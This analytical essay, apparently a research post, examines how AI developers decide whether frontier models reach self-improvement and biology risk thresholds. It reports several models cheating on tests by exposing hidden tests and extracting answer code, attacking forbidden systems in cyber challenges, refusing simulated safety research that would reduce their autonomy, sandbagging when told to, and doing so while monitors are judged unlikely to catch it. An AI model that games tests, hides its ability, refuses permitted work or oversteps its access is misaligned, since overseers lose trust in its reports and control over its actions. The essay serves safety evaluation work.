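In all five tests, OpenAI has already defined the problem, prepared the materials and chosen how to measure success. High scores on all five would therefore be good evidence of technical skill, but weaker evidence that the model can do an engineer's job.

### Why OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra below High

OpenAI stated that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached High in self-improvement. It charted their scores on five tests but didn't specify in its written explanation what score on any of them would have changed the verdict. Instead, OpenAI described what the models still did badly. Sol and Terra solved only some of the difficult debugging tasks. In PostTrainBench Lite, they chose data and ran experiments better than GPT-5.5, but often tried only a few strategies and could not reliably carry out a complete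 training plan. OpenAI wrote that Sol performed "strongly" on kernels.

The failures in debugging and post-training are relevant to the High threshold, because an engineer who often gets stuck or keeps returning to the same idea needs a lot of supervision. The inability to run full-scale training is much less relevant, because the threshold describes an assistant and few mid-career engineers could do that alone. METR, the outside evaluator, judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. This is also much less relevant to High, because full automation is OpenAI's definition of the Critical threshold.

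OpenAI was more specific about GPT-6 Astra in September. It reported that Astra scored 78.05% on the debugging test, better than Sol but below the indicative threshold for High. That score corresponds to solving 32 of 41 bugs. OpenAI didn't state the threshold in its discussion of the result, but if it were 80%, solving one more bug would have been enough to pass it.

With only 41 bugs in the set, chance could affect the score. If the bugs are a fair sample of those researchers encounter, a score of 78% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points at the 95% confidence level, so Astra's true success rate on such bugs could be 70% or 88%. OpenAI could reduce this uncertainty by adding more bugs, and it should have plenty. Repeating the test on the same 41 would show whether Astra was lucky on particular attempts, but not whether the set was unusually easy or hard.

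OpenAI's comments on Astra don't mention a High level for the other four tests. OpenAI again wrote that the model performed "strongly" on kernels, and that it beat Sol at speeding up small-scale training. Readers can therefore see that Astra missed one warning level, but not how the other results affected the verdict. If a model must pass every test to count as High, one narrow miss rules that out, but if OpenAI weighs the tests together, very good kernel results might make up for a few unsolved bugs.

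### The split between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol

Two and a half months later, OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High and GPT-6.2 Sol had not. Mowshowitz was not surprised by Astra's rating, given its abilities, and praised OpenAI for admitting it "rather than dodging". Neither the statement Mowshowitz quoted nor EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) includes a result that separated the two models.

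In this card, OpenAI divides its self-improvement evidence into "Evaluations used to assess High AI Self-Improvement capabilities" and "Additional informational assessments", whereas the two earlier cards put all five tests in a single list. The new division suggests that only some of the evidence counted towards the High verdict and that the two models had different results on that part. This is an improvement because critics can concentrate on the tests that matter, and OpenAI will find it harder to change which tests those are after seeing a model's scores.

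Astra probably didn't have to improve much to cross the threshold. The September model was between one and nine bugs below it on the debugging test, a gap that an ordinary update could have closed. If the verdict depended mainly on such a test, GPT-6.2 Sol might be below the threshold but only slightly less capable than Astra. It could also be far less capable. The verdict doesn't distinguish between these cases, but a company deciding how soon to prepare for the next model would want to know which is true.

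The models' prices complicate the comparison. Sol is cheaper, so for the same money a laboratory can run more copies of it or let it make more attempts. If Astra solves a problem on 60% of attempts and Sol on 40%, at least one of two independent attempts by Sol succeeds with probability 1 − 0.6², or 64%. For work in which researchers can easily recognise a correct solution, such as making a kernel faster, two copies of Sol would be slightly more useful than one of Astra. This reasoning doesn't hold when checking each answer takes as long as producing it. A comparison at equal cost would show whether Sol could have nearly the same effect on the company's research.

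OpenAI was using both models internally before it released them, so it could also have randomly assigned researchers to one or the other for a few weeks and compared the results. Letting researchers choose would be less informative, because they would probably use Astra for hard problems and Sol for easy ones, which might make Sol appear to succeed more often.

### How OpenAI's researchers use agents

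OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published three days after the GPT-6 Astra card, gives the company's most detailed account of what AI agents do in its research organisation. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays (about 25 hours) for every workday of human labour, roughly equivalent to one agent working around the clock for each person. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the humans' working time.

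*OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) described OpenAI's figure as more than three days of "research output" for each day of human work. But the figure measures effort, which OpenAI calculated from how long the agents ran. An agent that spends eight hours on a useless idea adds a full workday to the total. The difference matters because three days of real research output per human day would put OpenAI well past the High threshold.

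The figure can still be compared with the High threshold. At 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, the agents would give each researcher the help of one good engineer if an hour of agent time were worth about a third of an hour of an engineer's time (1/3.1 is 0.32). They would fall far short if it were worth a twentieth. OpenAI doesn't publish an estimate of this value, which would be the most useful number to have.

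Usage also varies widely around the average. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, used more than $600 worth of AI a day at OpenAI's customer prices, while the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth. If the benefit is as uneven as the usage, a minority may have the equivalent of several assistants while many others have less than one. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

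The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August 2026. OpenAI noted that this rise coincided with greater use of Codex, but also that its computing power had grown significantly since 2025. The data start in January 2025, so they can't provide the comparison with 2024 that the threshold calls for.

The August record was also set while OpenAI was restricting work on Astra. In the week after the restrictions of 7 August, the computing power allocated to training Astra-class models by reinforcement learning fell by a further 59.2%, and about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. Most of the reinforcement learning work on Astra between 20 July and 6 August had been intended to test new safety and security measures. Counts of experiments and agent hours measure activity, which can be high even while work on the company's best models slows down,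 so higher counts don't always mean faster progress.

OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of research activity, using a list developed by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The list has six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Every kind of activity grew between January and August, with notable increases in help with technical problems and the monitoring of training runs. Writing research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January. High-level planning remained a tiny share of the total.

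That last result fits OpenAI's statement that people still set research priorities. But OpenAI measured the share in tokens, and planning takes far fewer tokens than programming. An agent can suggest an experiment in one sentence and then write ten thousand lines of code for it. To find out how much agents influence decisions, OpenAI would need to trace where its successful research ideas came from.

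The most useful evidence is whether agents complete the tasks researchers give them. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether real sessions succeeded and to estimate how long each task would have taken a person. From January to July, success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty. However, researchers stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

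These success rates may be misleading because OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Those tasks may include many of the failures that are hardest to notice, such as a plausible but wrong analysis. The kinds of tasks that researchers gave agents also changed. If researchers learned during the year which tasks agents do well, success rates would have risen even with the same model.

Agents also appear to have replaced some human help. Posts to one of OpenAI's main internal technical support channels declined during 2026, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. Several teams saw fewer people come to their office hours, and one team stopped holding them. This saves skilled people time. It is also unusually good evidence, because nobody had to estimate their own productivity, and a researcher who got bad answers from an agent would presumably have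 gone back to asking a colleague.

OpenAI concluded that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" by September. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It had just reported that GPT-6 Astra was below its warning level for High on the debugging test. Both statements can be true, because an intern is less useful than a mid-career engineer. But the threshold is about total impact, and several good interns might help a researcher as much as one engineer.

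### Anthropic's staff surveys

Anthropic has relied more openly on the opinions of its staff. When it decided in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for entry-level research, the model had already saturated most of the automated tests. The company based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None believed that better scaffolding and tools could make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

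The employees also estimated how much more productive the model made them. Their answers ranged from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152% and a median of 100%, which means getting twice as much done. That sounds much like having a capable assistant, but OpenAI didn't rate any released model High until nine months later. The companies may have judged similar models differently, or the respondents may have overestimated their gains.

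People are often bad at estimating such gains. In an experiment that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. The tools were much weaker than those of 2026, so the result is weak evidence about whether current models help. But it shows that a group of skilled users can be wrong even about the direction of the effect.

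Surveys that ask whether a model could replace staff have a different problem, because respondents have to imagine the model with tools that don't exist yet. In April 2026, Anthropic asked 18 employees about Claude Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffold. Anthropic suspected that discussing the answers with respondents would have lowered these numbers, as it had with the previous model.

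Such conversations can clear up real misunderstandings, such as what "replace" means. But if a company questions only the employees who gave worrying answers, its corrections can only reduce the number of worrying answers. It should also question those who said no. Employees also have a stake in the answer, because a yes could bring stricter rules for their own work and they may own shares in the company. An anonymous survey of a larger random sample, with the questions fixed in advance, would be more convincing and take little effort.

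Employees also reported that Mythos Preview multiplied their productivity by about four on average. Anthropic didn't treat this as evidence that AI progress had doubled. A simple model shows why it might not have. Suppose that progress depends on research labour *L* and computing power *C* in the proportion

*L*^*a* × *C*^(1 − *a*),

where *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how much labour matters. If labour becomes four times as productive and computing power stays the same, progress becomes 4^*a* times as fast. With *a* at 0.5, it doubles. With *a* at 0.3, it becomes about 1.5 times as fast, and labour would have to become roughly ten times as productive for progress to double. Nobody knows the right value of *a* for AI research, and it may change as agents take over more of the work.

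### Trends in capability

A developer can check whether models are improving faster than before, without estimating productivity. This requires measuring old and new models on the same scale, which is hard because old models fail almost every current test and new models score near the maximum on the old ones.

Epoch AI built such a scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, by combining many benchmarks. It assigns each model *m* a capability *C*_*m*, and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D*_*b* and a slope *α*_*b*. The expected score is

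1 / (1 + e^(−*α*_*b*(*C*_*m* − *D*_*b*))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI chooses the capability and difficulty values that best fit all the known scores. Because many models have been tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, the index can compare two models that have no benchmark in common.

A developer can look for acceleration by plotting the capability of its best models against their release dates and comparing the recent slope with the earlier one. Anthropic did this for Mythos Preview and found that its progress had sped up. It attributed the gains it could identify to human research rather than help from AI, so it did not consider its threshold met.

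The method suits Anthropic's threshold well, because the threshold concerns the overall rate of progress, but the result depends on several choices. With only a few models in the recent period, one exceptional release can make the line much steeper, and moving the starting point by a few months can change the answer. The result also depends on the capability scale. Multiplying every value by ten leaves the ratio of the two slopes unchanged, but stretching only the upper part of the scale would make recent progress look faster, and capability has no natural unit that would show which scale is correct.

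Anthropic also can't tell from a steeper line alone what caused it. To attribute the change to human work, the company has to trace individual improvements back to the people or models responsible. This gets harder as AI writes more of the code and runs more of the experiments, because most improvements will then involve both people and models. The trend also lags behind the research. If a model starts to speed up research in March, the effect will appear in the index only when the company releases models that benefited from it.

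OpenAI has begun to use a similar measure. Mowshowitz's review of the GPT-6.2 card covers an "OpenAI Epoch Capabilities Index" after the self-improvement tests. Such an index is most relevant to OpenAI's lagging indicator for Critical, which concerns the pace of progress. It is of little use for distinguishing GPT-6.2 Astra from GPT-6.2 Sol, because it would only rank them without showing how much each helps researchers.

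### Google DeepMind's research tasks

Google DeepMind has used RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems that METR designed and tested on human experts. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code, and a score of 1 means the solution matches an expert's reference solution. In its February 2026 model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the company reported an average score of 1.27, compared with 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. On one problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the running time of a training program from 300 seconds to 47, while the expert's solution cut it to 94.

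Gemini 3.1 Pro nevertheless remained below Google DeepMind's early-warning score for AI research. The company evidently expects a model to do much better than a human expert on such problems before it comes close to accelerating AI development. This is defensible, since the problems take hours and have clear scores, while real research takes months and often has no clear score. But it means a model can be below the early-warning score and still be at least as good as an engineer on tasks of this kind.

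Like OpenAI in its NanoGPT test, Google DeepMind asks a model to make a training program faster and compares the result with a human solution. Google DeepMind uses one expert's reference solution, while OpenAI uses the best human solution so far, which is a much higher standard. A model could easily beat the expert and still be well behind the record, so it could count as "better than humans" on Google DeepMind's test but not on OpenAI's.

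### Whether the scores match the observed speed-up

Test scores and observations from inside the companies both show that models help much more with research than they did a year ago. At OpenAI, each new flagship model did better on the debugging test, and researchers gave models longer tasks and got successful results more often. Both kinds of evidence also show that agents do best when a person has defined the problem.

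The test results and usage data differ more on how close the models are to matching an engineer. GPT-6 Astra's score on the debugging test corresponds to solving 32 of 41 bugs, each of which had taken researchers hours or days. In everyday use, researchers stepped in during most of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. This is partly because the usage data end in July and mostly describe older models. But everyday tasks are also less clearly defined than a test, and a researcher may interrupt an agent because giving it a hint is quicker than waiting, so the number of interventions doesn't show whether agents were stuck or just slow.

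The increase in activity, however, looks larger than the test scores alone would suggest. The agents' total running time more than tripled relative to human work in under three months, while no test score rose nearly as much. Once a model becomes reliable enough that people stop watching it, they can run four agents instead of one, so a small improvement in reliability can cause a large increase in use. Alternatively, researchers may simply have become less careful about what they spend on agents. OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to rise more slowly than these measures.

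When OpenAI judges a new model, the timing of the evidence matters as much as the quality. OpenAI has test results within days, but it learns how a model affects research only after people have worked with it for weeks or months, so it has to decide from the tests and correct itself later. Usage data from one model can help OpenAI judge the next if it checks which test scores predicted a real saving in researchers' time. An indicative threshold set this way would have a much firmer basis than a survey or a round number.

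## Checking that a low score is a true one

A low score is evidence that a model falls below a threshold only if the model did badly because it lacks the ability. A model can also do badly because it refused, ran out of time, faced an impossible task or didn't try. Testers look for signs of these problems mainly in transcripts, the records of what the model wrote and did during a test.

| Problem | Sign | Remedy |
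|---|---|---|
| Refusals counted as failures | The model declines the task | Test a helpful-only variant, or count refusals as correct |
| Broken or unsolvable tasks | No model ever solves the task, or good answers get no credit | Have a person attempt the task under the same conditions; repair the grading |
| Time and output limits | Attempts stop halfway; scores rise when the limit does | Raise the limit until scores level off |
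| Cheating | The model gets the answer without doing the task | Close the loophole and repeat the test; report the score under each way of counting |
| Evaluation awareness | The model mentions in its reasoning that this may be a test | Build tests from real work |
| Sandbagging | Accuracy falls when the model has a reason to do badly | Train the model further on the task; add a margin to the score |

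Refusals, broken tasks and limits are mostly matters of test design, and a careful tester can usually correct them. Cheating, evaluation awareness and sandbagging are harder to correct for, because the tester has to work out what the model would have done without them.

### Refusals, broken tasks and limits

Counting refusals as correct answers has a larger effect on newer models, because they refuse more. OpenAI reported that this adjustment raised GPT-6 Astra's score on the test of hands-on biological knowledge from 63.33% to 90%, above the warning level of 80%. On a test of finding errors in published laboratory procedures, the adjustment raised Astra's score only from 41.36% to 45.37%. Refusals therefore can't explain why Astra scored below that test's warning level of 54%, since it would have done so even if it had answered every refused question correctly.

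Refusals could also distort tests of a model's ability to do AI research. In late 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused to help with simulated safety research, often because the work would reduce models' autonomy or contribute to the models' own training. A tester who counted these refusals as failures would underestimate what the models could do for a laboratory.

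An unsolvable task is fairly easy to spot once several strong models have failed it, but faulty grading is harder to notice because some models still score well. OpenAI found that the public grading program for SEC-bench Pro, which tests whether models can find flaws in browsers' JavaScript engines, could not reliably trace a crash to the code responsible. This limited the score that even a perfect model could get. OpenAI added an AI agent that reviews each attempt and checks whether repairing the code in question stops the crash. Its July results for GPT-5.6 used the old grading, so they may be too low.

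Limits on time and output are the simplest problem to fix, because the developer chose them and can raise them.

### Leaked answers

If a model has seen the answers to a test, its score is too high. This is a problem for a developer that wants to show what the model can do, but it makes it safer to conclude that the model falls below a risk threshold. A model that stays below a warning level with the help of leaked answers would presumably score even lower without them.

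Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench shows how a leak can work. In one task OpenAI described, Astra failed to exploit the browser flaw it had been given, then remembered a different published flaw in the same old version of the software and used that instead. Since Astra's score was high, a leak like this could only have made OpenAI too cautious.

The same is true of the protein test in which some early checkpoints inferred that only one of the five candidates was correct. A model that had inferred this could pick a candidate at random and be right 20% of the time. With four attempts at each problem, which is how OpenAI scored the test for GPT-5.6, it would succeed at least once on 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, of the problems. That is almost twice the warning level of 30%, so a model with no knowledge of proteins would have triggered a false alarm.

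Leaked test answers can still lead a developer to wrongly rule out high-risk capability if it overcorrects and dismisses a high score that the model mostly earned. Running a fresh version of the test, as OpenAI did with ExploitBench, is much better than guessing how many points to take off.

### Cheating in METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating can make a score too high if testers miss it and give the model credit for work it didn't do. It can also make a score too low if testers catch it and record a failure, because the model might have solved the task honestly if there had been no shortcut.

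METR (2026) had this problem in June, when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one case, Sol put code in its trial submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

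METR's estimate depended mainly on how it counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, of which 50 are honest successes, 30 are honest failures and 20 are cheating. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 62.5% (50/80) if the testers leave those attempts out. The 50% figure is accurate only if the model could not have solved any of those 20 tasks honestly, and the 70% figure only if it could have solved all of them. The 62.5% figure is accurate only if the model would have done as well on them as on the rest, which is doubtful if it cheats mostly when a task is too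 hard.

In METR's test the gap was far wider, because the estimate of a long time horizon depends on a few long tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reported that only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more. When METR left out the attempts with cheating, it had no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval was 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, which is so high that readers can learn almost nothing from the interval about how good the model might be.

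The limits of METR's task set added to the uncertainty caused by cheating. According to The Decoder, Claude Mythos Preview had been the first model to reach the range where METR runs out of tasks. Even a model that never cheated would have been hard to measure on this set if its estimate was 70 hours.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The standard figure, 11.3 hours, would have been misleading by itself. It put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February, and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

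METR instead relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks. It therefore judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement.

This is a reasonable argument for the Critical threshold, which is far above what the best models could do in June. But it assumes that Sol was not an exceptional leap, and the time horizon was the measurement most likely to reveal one. METR did not assess the High threshold, where the argument would be much weaker because Sol's leading rivals might have been at that level too.

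How cheating is scored also affects OpenAI's own self-improvement tests. PostTrainBench Lite gives cheating attempts a zero, which is the right way to compare models but the less cautious choice for ruling out high-risk capability. OpenAI could also publish the score without those attempts, along with the number of attempts excluded.

#### How much models cheat, and why

Cheating rates vary a lot between tests. In AISI's cyber tests, which OpenAI summarised, Sol attempted to cheat in 12% of samples and GPT-5.5 in 15%. METR noted that prompts and task wording can affect the rate. OpenAI thinks Sol's cheating may result partly from training meant to make the model more persistent, since a model that keeps trying may turn to forbidden methods.

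Testers who want a usable score can prevent much of the cheating by stating the rules clearly, which takes almost no effort. AISI put GPT-6 Astra through simulated hacking challenges in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet use, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500.

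In a cyber test, cheating may be evidence of the ability the developer is trying to rule out. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI took some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and hid a second flag in a nearby part of the test system that the model had no permission to attack. Reaching it took about as much skill as solving one of the easier problems. At maximum effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden system in 55.4% of attempts. A tester who looked only at the official score would record these attempts as failures, although some of them involved real hacking. Before concluding that a model falls below a cyber threshold, a developer should have experts check whether its shortcuts were exploits.

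Astra never attacked the forbidden system, and it solved 1.3% of the assigned problems honestly. OpenAI attributes the absence of attacks to penalising cheating across many other training tasks. But METR had warned in June that if later models visibly misbehaved much less, it might worry that they had learned to avoid detection. It took some comfort from how openly Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. Astra's result fits both explanations, though its behaviour in AISI's simulations shows that it still sometimes broke rules.

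### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It doesn't necessarily lower a capability score. Most hacking puzzles and programming problems look like tests, and a model can recognize them as tests and still perform as well as it can. Awareness matters if the model has some reason to do badly, or if it becomes careless because nothing real seems to be at stake.

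Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, studied Sol before its release. OpenAI reported that Sol mentioned in 16% of samples that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. An earlier checkpoint of GPT-5.5 did so in 43%. Apollo cautioned that the lower rate could mean either that Sol was less aware of being tested or that it was just as aware and mentioned it less often. Transcripts can't settle this, because they show only what a model writes.

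In its own tests, by contrast, OpenAI found slightly more "metagaming" in Sol than in GPT-5.5. Metagaming is OpenAI's term for reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. Both results can be true because metagaming is a broader category and the tests were different. But they show that a single percentage is a poor measure of what a model has noticed.

A model can also suspect that it is being tested but misunderstand the test's purpose. In one of Apollo's sandbagging assessments, Sol was completely wrong about the purpose in about 70% of samples. In earlier OpenAI experiments, a model's reasoning about its situation became so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was in an alignment evaluation. A model that misunderstands a test may change its behaviour in a way the testers didn't plan for and can't easily interpret.

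Awareness rose again with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reported that Apollo found it in 41.1% of Astra's samples and 27.7% of GPT-5.5's at the second-highest effort setting in the comparison. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo had found 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint only a few months before, so the figures from the two rounds are clearly not comparable, and Astra's 41.1% doesn't mean that awareness had more than doubled since Sol. Because awareness was so high and it had only three days for testing, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction.

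OpenAI then reported more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz inferred that, unless OpenAI changes course, future Astra models will always detect when they are being tested. That is a guess based on a short trend, but it is a sensible assumption for test designers. Mowshowitz also noticed that scores on the biology tests for the High level had fallen slightly, and worried about sandbagging. A slight fall is weak evidence of sandbagging, because the model's refusals or chance could also have caused it.

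The finding matters more for GPT-6.2 Sol's self-improvement rating, which depends on low scores being accurate, than for GPT-6.2 Astra's, which is already High. If Sol resembles Astra in this respect, OpenAI needs evidence that Sol put as much effort into the tests as it puts into real work.

#### More realistic tests

Testers can reduce a model's awareness of being tested by making tests more like ordinary use. In one set of simulated research tasks for Claude models, testers improved the scaffold and asked Sonnet 4.5 to compare the new transcripts with the old ones. It judged the new ones less test-like 74% of the time. On those tasks, the preview of Opus 4.5 showed slightly less unprompted awareness than Sonnet 4.5, but that result is ambiguous for the same reason as Sol's.

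OpenAI goes further by replaying real conversations. It takes a past programming session by one of its employees, restores the files, and lets the new model write the next turn while another model simulates the tools. In 54,218 such tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases and Sol's in 2.8%. The rate in the original sessions was 0.76%, even though those were real work, so some of the apparent awareness is a false alarm. The replays are realistic, but Astra no longer consistently treats them as real work.

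OpenAI uses these replays to study behaviour, but a similar comparison could test for hidden ability. If a model regularly solves problems for employees that it fails on tests of similar difficulty, it is probably underperforming on the tests. The comparison works only after people have used the model for some time, so it is more useful for reassessing a model than for reaching the first verdict.

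### Tests for sandbagging

OpenAI's framework defines sandbagging to include any ability and tendency to respond to evaluations in a way that "significantly diverges from performance under real conditions". This is broader than deliberate underperformance, since it also covers a model that behaves unusually well because it suspects a test. For ruling out a capability, though, the concern is a model that deliberately underperforms.

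The usual test is to ask a model the same kind of questions with and without a reason to get them wrong. OpenAI reported that Sol's accuracy did not drop when Apollo gave it such a reason. AISI looked for a related problem, deliberately poor work on AI safety research, and found no confirmed cases when Sol worked unprompted. OpenAI reported that AISI found the same for Astra.

Apollo's result is good evidence that Sol did not respond to that particular incentive. It can't rule out sandbagging in general, because the test compares performance under two conditions, and a model that always held back on questions about hacking would do equally badly in both and go undetected. Sol's frequent confusion in Apollo's other assessment is another reason for caution, since a model that misreads the situation may not respond to the incentive the testers intended.

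OpenAI separately tested how well Astra could sandbag if told to. On a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, instructions to underperform cut the accuracy of both Astra and Sol from 84.8% to 68.9%. On an internal programming test, Sol did not underperform even when told to. OpenAI also checked whether its monitors would detect sandbagging, and concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried it in secret. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists this among the most important things to know about the release.

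These experiments show what Astra can do when instructed, and OpenAI has not reported that Astra sandbagged on its capability tests on its own. But they weaken the argument that developers would have noticed any sandbagging. If Astra had held back by about 16 points on the debugging test, as it did on the multiple-choice test, its true score would have been about 94% instead of 78%. Nothing suggests that it did, but OpenAI couldn't rely on its monitors to rule it out.

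Comparing the ordinary model with a helpful-only variant, which is trained not to refuse, can provide some independent evidence of whether a low score is accurate. If the ordinary model were sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) on biology tests, and the extra training removed that habit along with the refusals, the variant should do much better. On a test of predicting how mutations affect a protein, the ordinary Astra scored 0.40 and the variant 0.35. On a test of predicting how a virus evolves, where lower is better, they scored 13.13 and 12.58. These differences are small and point in opposite directions, so they give no sign of hidden ability. However, training a model not to refuse may not stop it from sandbagging.

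A more demanding check is to train the model directly on the tested skill, rewarding correct answers. A model that has been holding back should improve much faster than one that is learning from scratch. But if the model never gives its best answers during training, the developer can't reward them, so the developer also needs to show it examples of good solutions. OpenAI's debugging test, for example, has only 41 problems, so the company would need many more of the same kind to train on.

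### OpenAI's fallback: a conservative upper bound

If a model sandbags, OpenAI says it could either find an elicitation method that overcomes the problem or use "a conservative upper bound of the model's non-sandbagged evaluation results". OpenAI doesn't explain how to calculate this bound.

The most natural method is to count every sandbagged attempt as a success, as OpenAI already does with refusals. Suppose a model makes 200 attempts, of which 90 succeed, 100 fail and 10 show clear signs of sandbagging. Leaving out those 10 gives a score of 90/190, or 47%. Counting them as successes gives a more cautious score of 100/200, or 50%.

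Both figures assume that the testers found every sandbagged attempt. If they find only a share *r* of them, the 10 they found imply a total of about 10/*r*, and the rest are among the apparent failures. With *s* successes, *d* detected cases and *n* attempts, the upper bound becomes

(*s* + *d*/*r*) / *n*.

If the testers catch half of the cases, the bound is (90 + 20)/200, or 55%. If they catch a tenth, it is (90 + 100)/200, or 95%, which is far too high to rule anything out. A developer could estimate *r* by telling the model to sandbag and measuring how often its monitors detect it, much as OpenAI did with Astra. But a model that sandbagged without being told to might do so differently, so this estimate would be uncertain.

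This is why the method works for refusals but may fail for sandbagging. Refusals are visible, so *r* is close to 1 and the bound is only slightly higher than necessary. The better a model is at hiding sandbagging, the less useful the bound is.

Another gap in the fallback is that OpenAI would apply it only after finding sandbagging. If monitors catch a tenth of sandbagged attempts, the chance that they miss all of 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. OpenAI would then make no adjustment and publish a score that was too low.

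No developer appears to have applied the fallback to a model because of sandbagging. OpenAI has reported on sandbagging in its system cards since at least December 2025, when the GPT-5.2 card included a section on it. OpenAI had no reason to use the fallback for GPT-5.6 because Apollo found no drop in accuracy. In the Astra card, OpenAI does use the phrase "conservative upper bound", but for biology scores that count refusals as successes. It made no similar adjustment to Astra's debugging score, though it expressed doubt in the same card that it could catch covert sandbagging.

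*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) proposed a simpler rule, under which the developer would always add a safety buffer to its results to allow for what better elicitation or tests might bring out. Because the buffer would always apply, it would also cover sandbagging that nobody had noticed. The right size is hard to choose. A buffer of two or three points would offset little of a 16-point drop, while a 16-point buffer would push many models over a warning level when their true scores are below it.

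## Getting from test scores to a verdict

OpenAI defines its thresholds in words, so test scores alone can't settle whether a model has reached one. Someone has to decide whether a score of 78% on a set of bugs, or a failed search for browser flaws, means that the model lacks the ability described. OpenAI's procedure specifies who makes this decision and what evidence they see, but mostly leaves it to them to judge how the evidence supports a verdict.

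### OpenAI's procedure

OpenAI first runs automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations, on every model its framework covers. Each test has an indicative threshold. Staff then compile a Capabilities Report, which contains the scores and anything that should affect how people interpret them, such as a faulty grading program or a high rate of refusals.

The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company. The group can find that the model has crossed a threshold and recommend safeguards, or find that it has not and recommend no further action. If the group needs more evidence, it can request one of the slower deep dives. It can also ask independent specialists for their opinion of the evidence.

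The group only advises. OpenAI's chief executive, or a designee, makes every final decision and can do so without the group, which can't block a decision by stalling. The leadership also appoints the group's members, for renewable one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the group's own final decisions when needed. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision, but the framework doesn't require either to approve a release beforehand.

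The people who decide on the release therefore appoint the people who recommend a verdict. The verdicts can still be right, and OpenAI has some internal checks. It records the group's decisions and reasons, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for sensitive information. An engineer who knows that a test went badly can find out that the company relied on it and file a complaint.

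The group also approves OpenAI's threat models, its accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm. This helps keep decisions consistent. But if a threat model omits a route to harm, the same group that overlooked it will judge whether a new model is dangerous.

### When low scores are enough

OpenAI treats low and high scores differently. If a model stays under the indicative thresholds, the group may conclude without further study that the model is below High or Critical. If the model exceeds them, the group makes a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence, including how sound the tests were. It can then decide, if it has a good reason, that the model hasn't crossed the capability threshold despite the high score.

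This makes sense only if the indicative thresholds are low, because clearing a dangerous model is a worse mistake than restricting a harmless one. Doctors use screening tests in the same way. With a cheap test that misses almost nobody who is ill, they can send most people home and give those who test positive a slower, more exact examination. A test that missed many sick people would be unsuitable for this, even if it never gave a false positive.

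OpenAI's biology tests are the best place to check how low the thresholds are, because OpenAI explained in the GPT-5.6 card where each threshold came from.

| Biology test | Level | Indicative threshold | Basis | Best GPT-5.6 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | High | 31% | About the 80th percentile of 36 virologists | 55.5% |
| Correcting published procedures | High | 54% | 80th percentile of 19 scientists with PhDs | 43.5% |
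| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | High | 80% | Experts' most common answers | 84.1%, with refusals counted as correct |
| Correcting unpublished procedures | High | 36.4% | 80th percentile of 12 scientists with PhDs | 48.0% |
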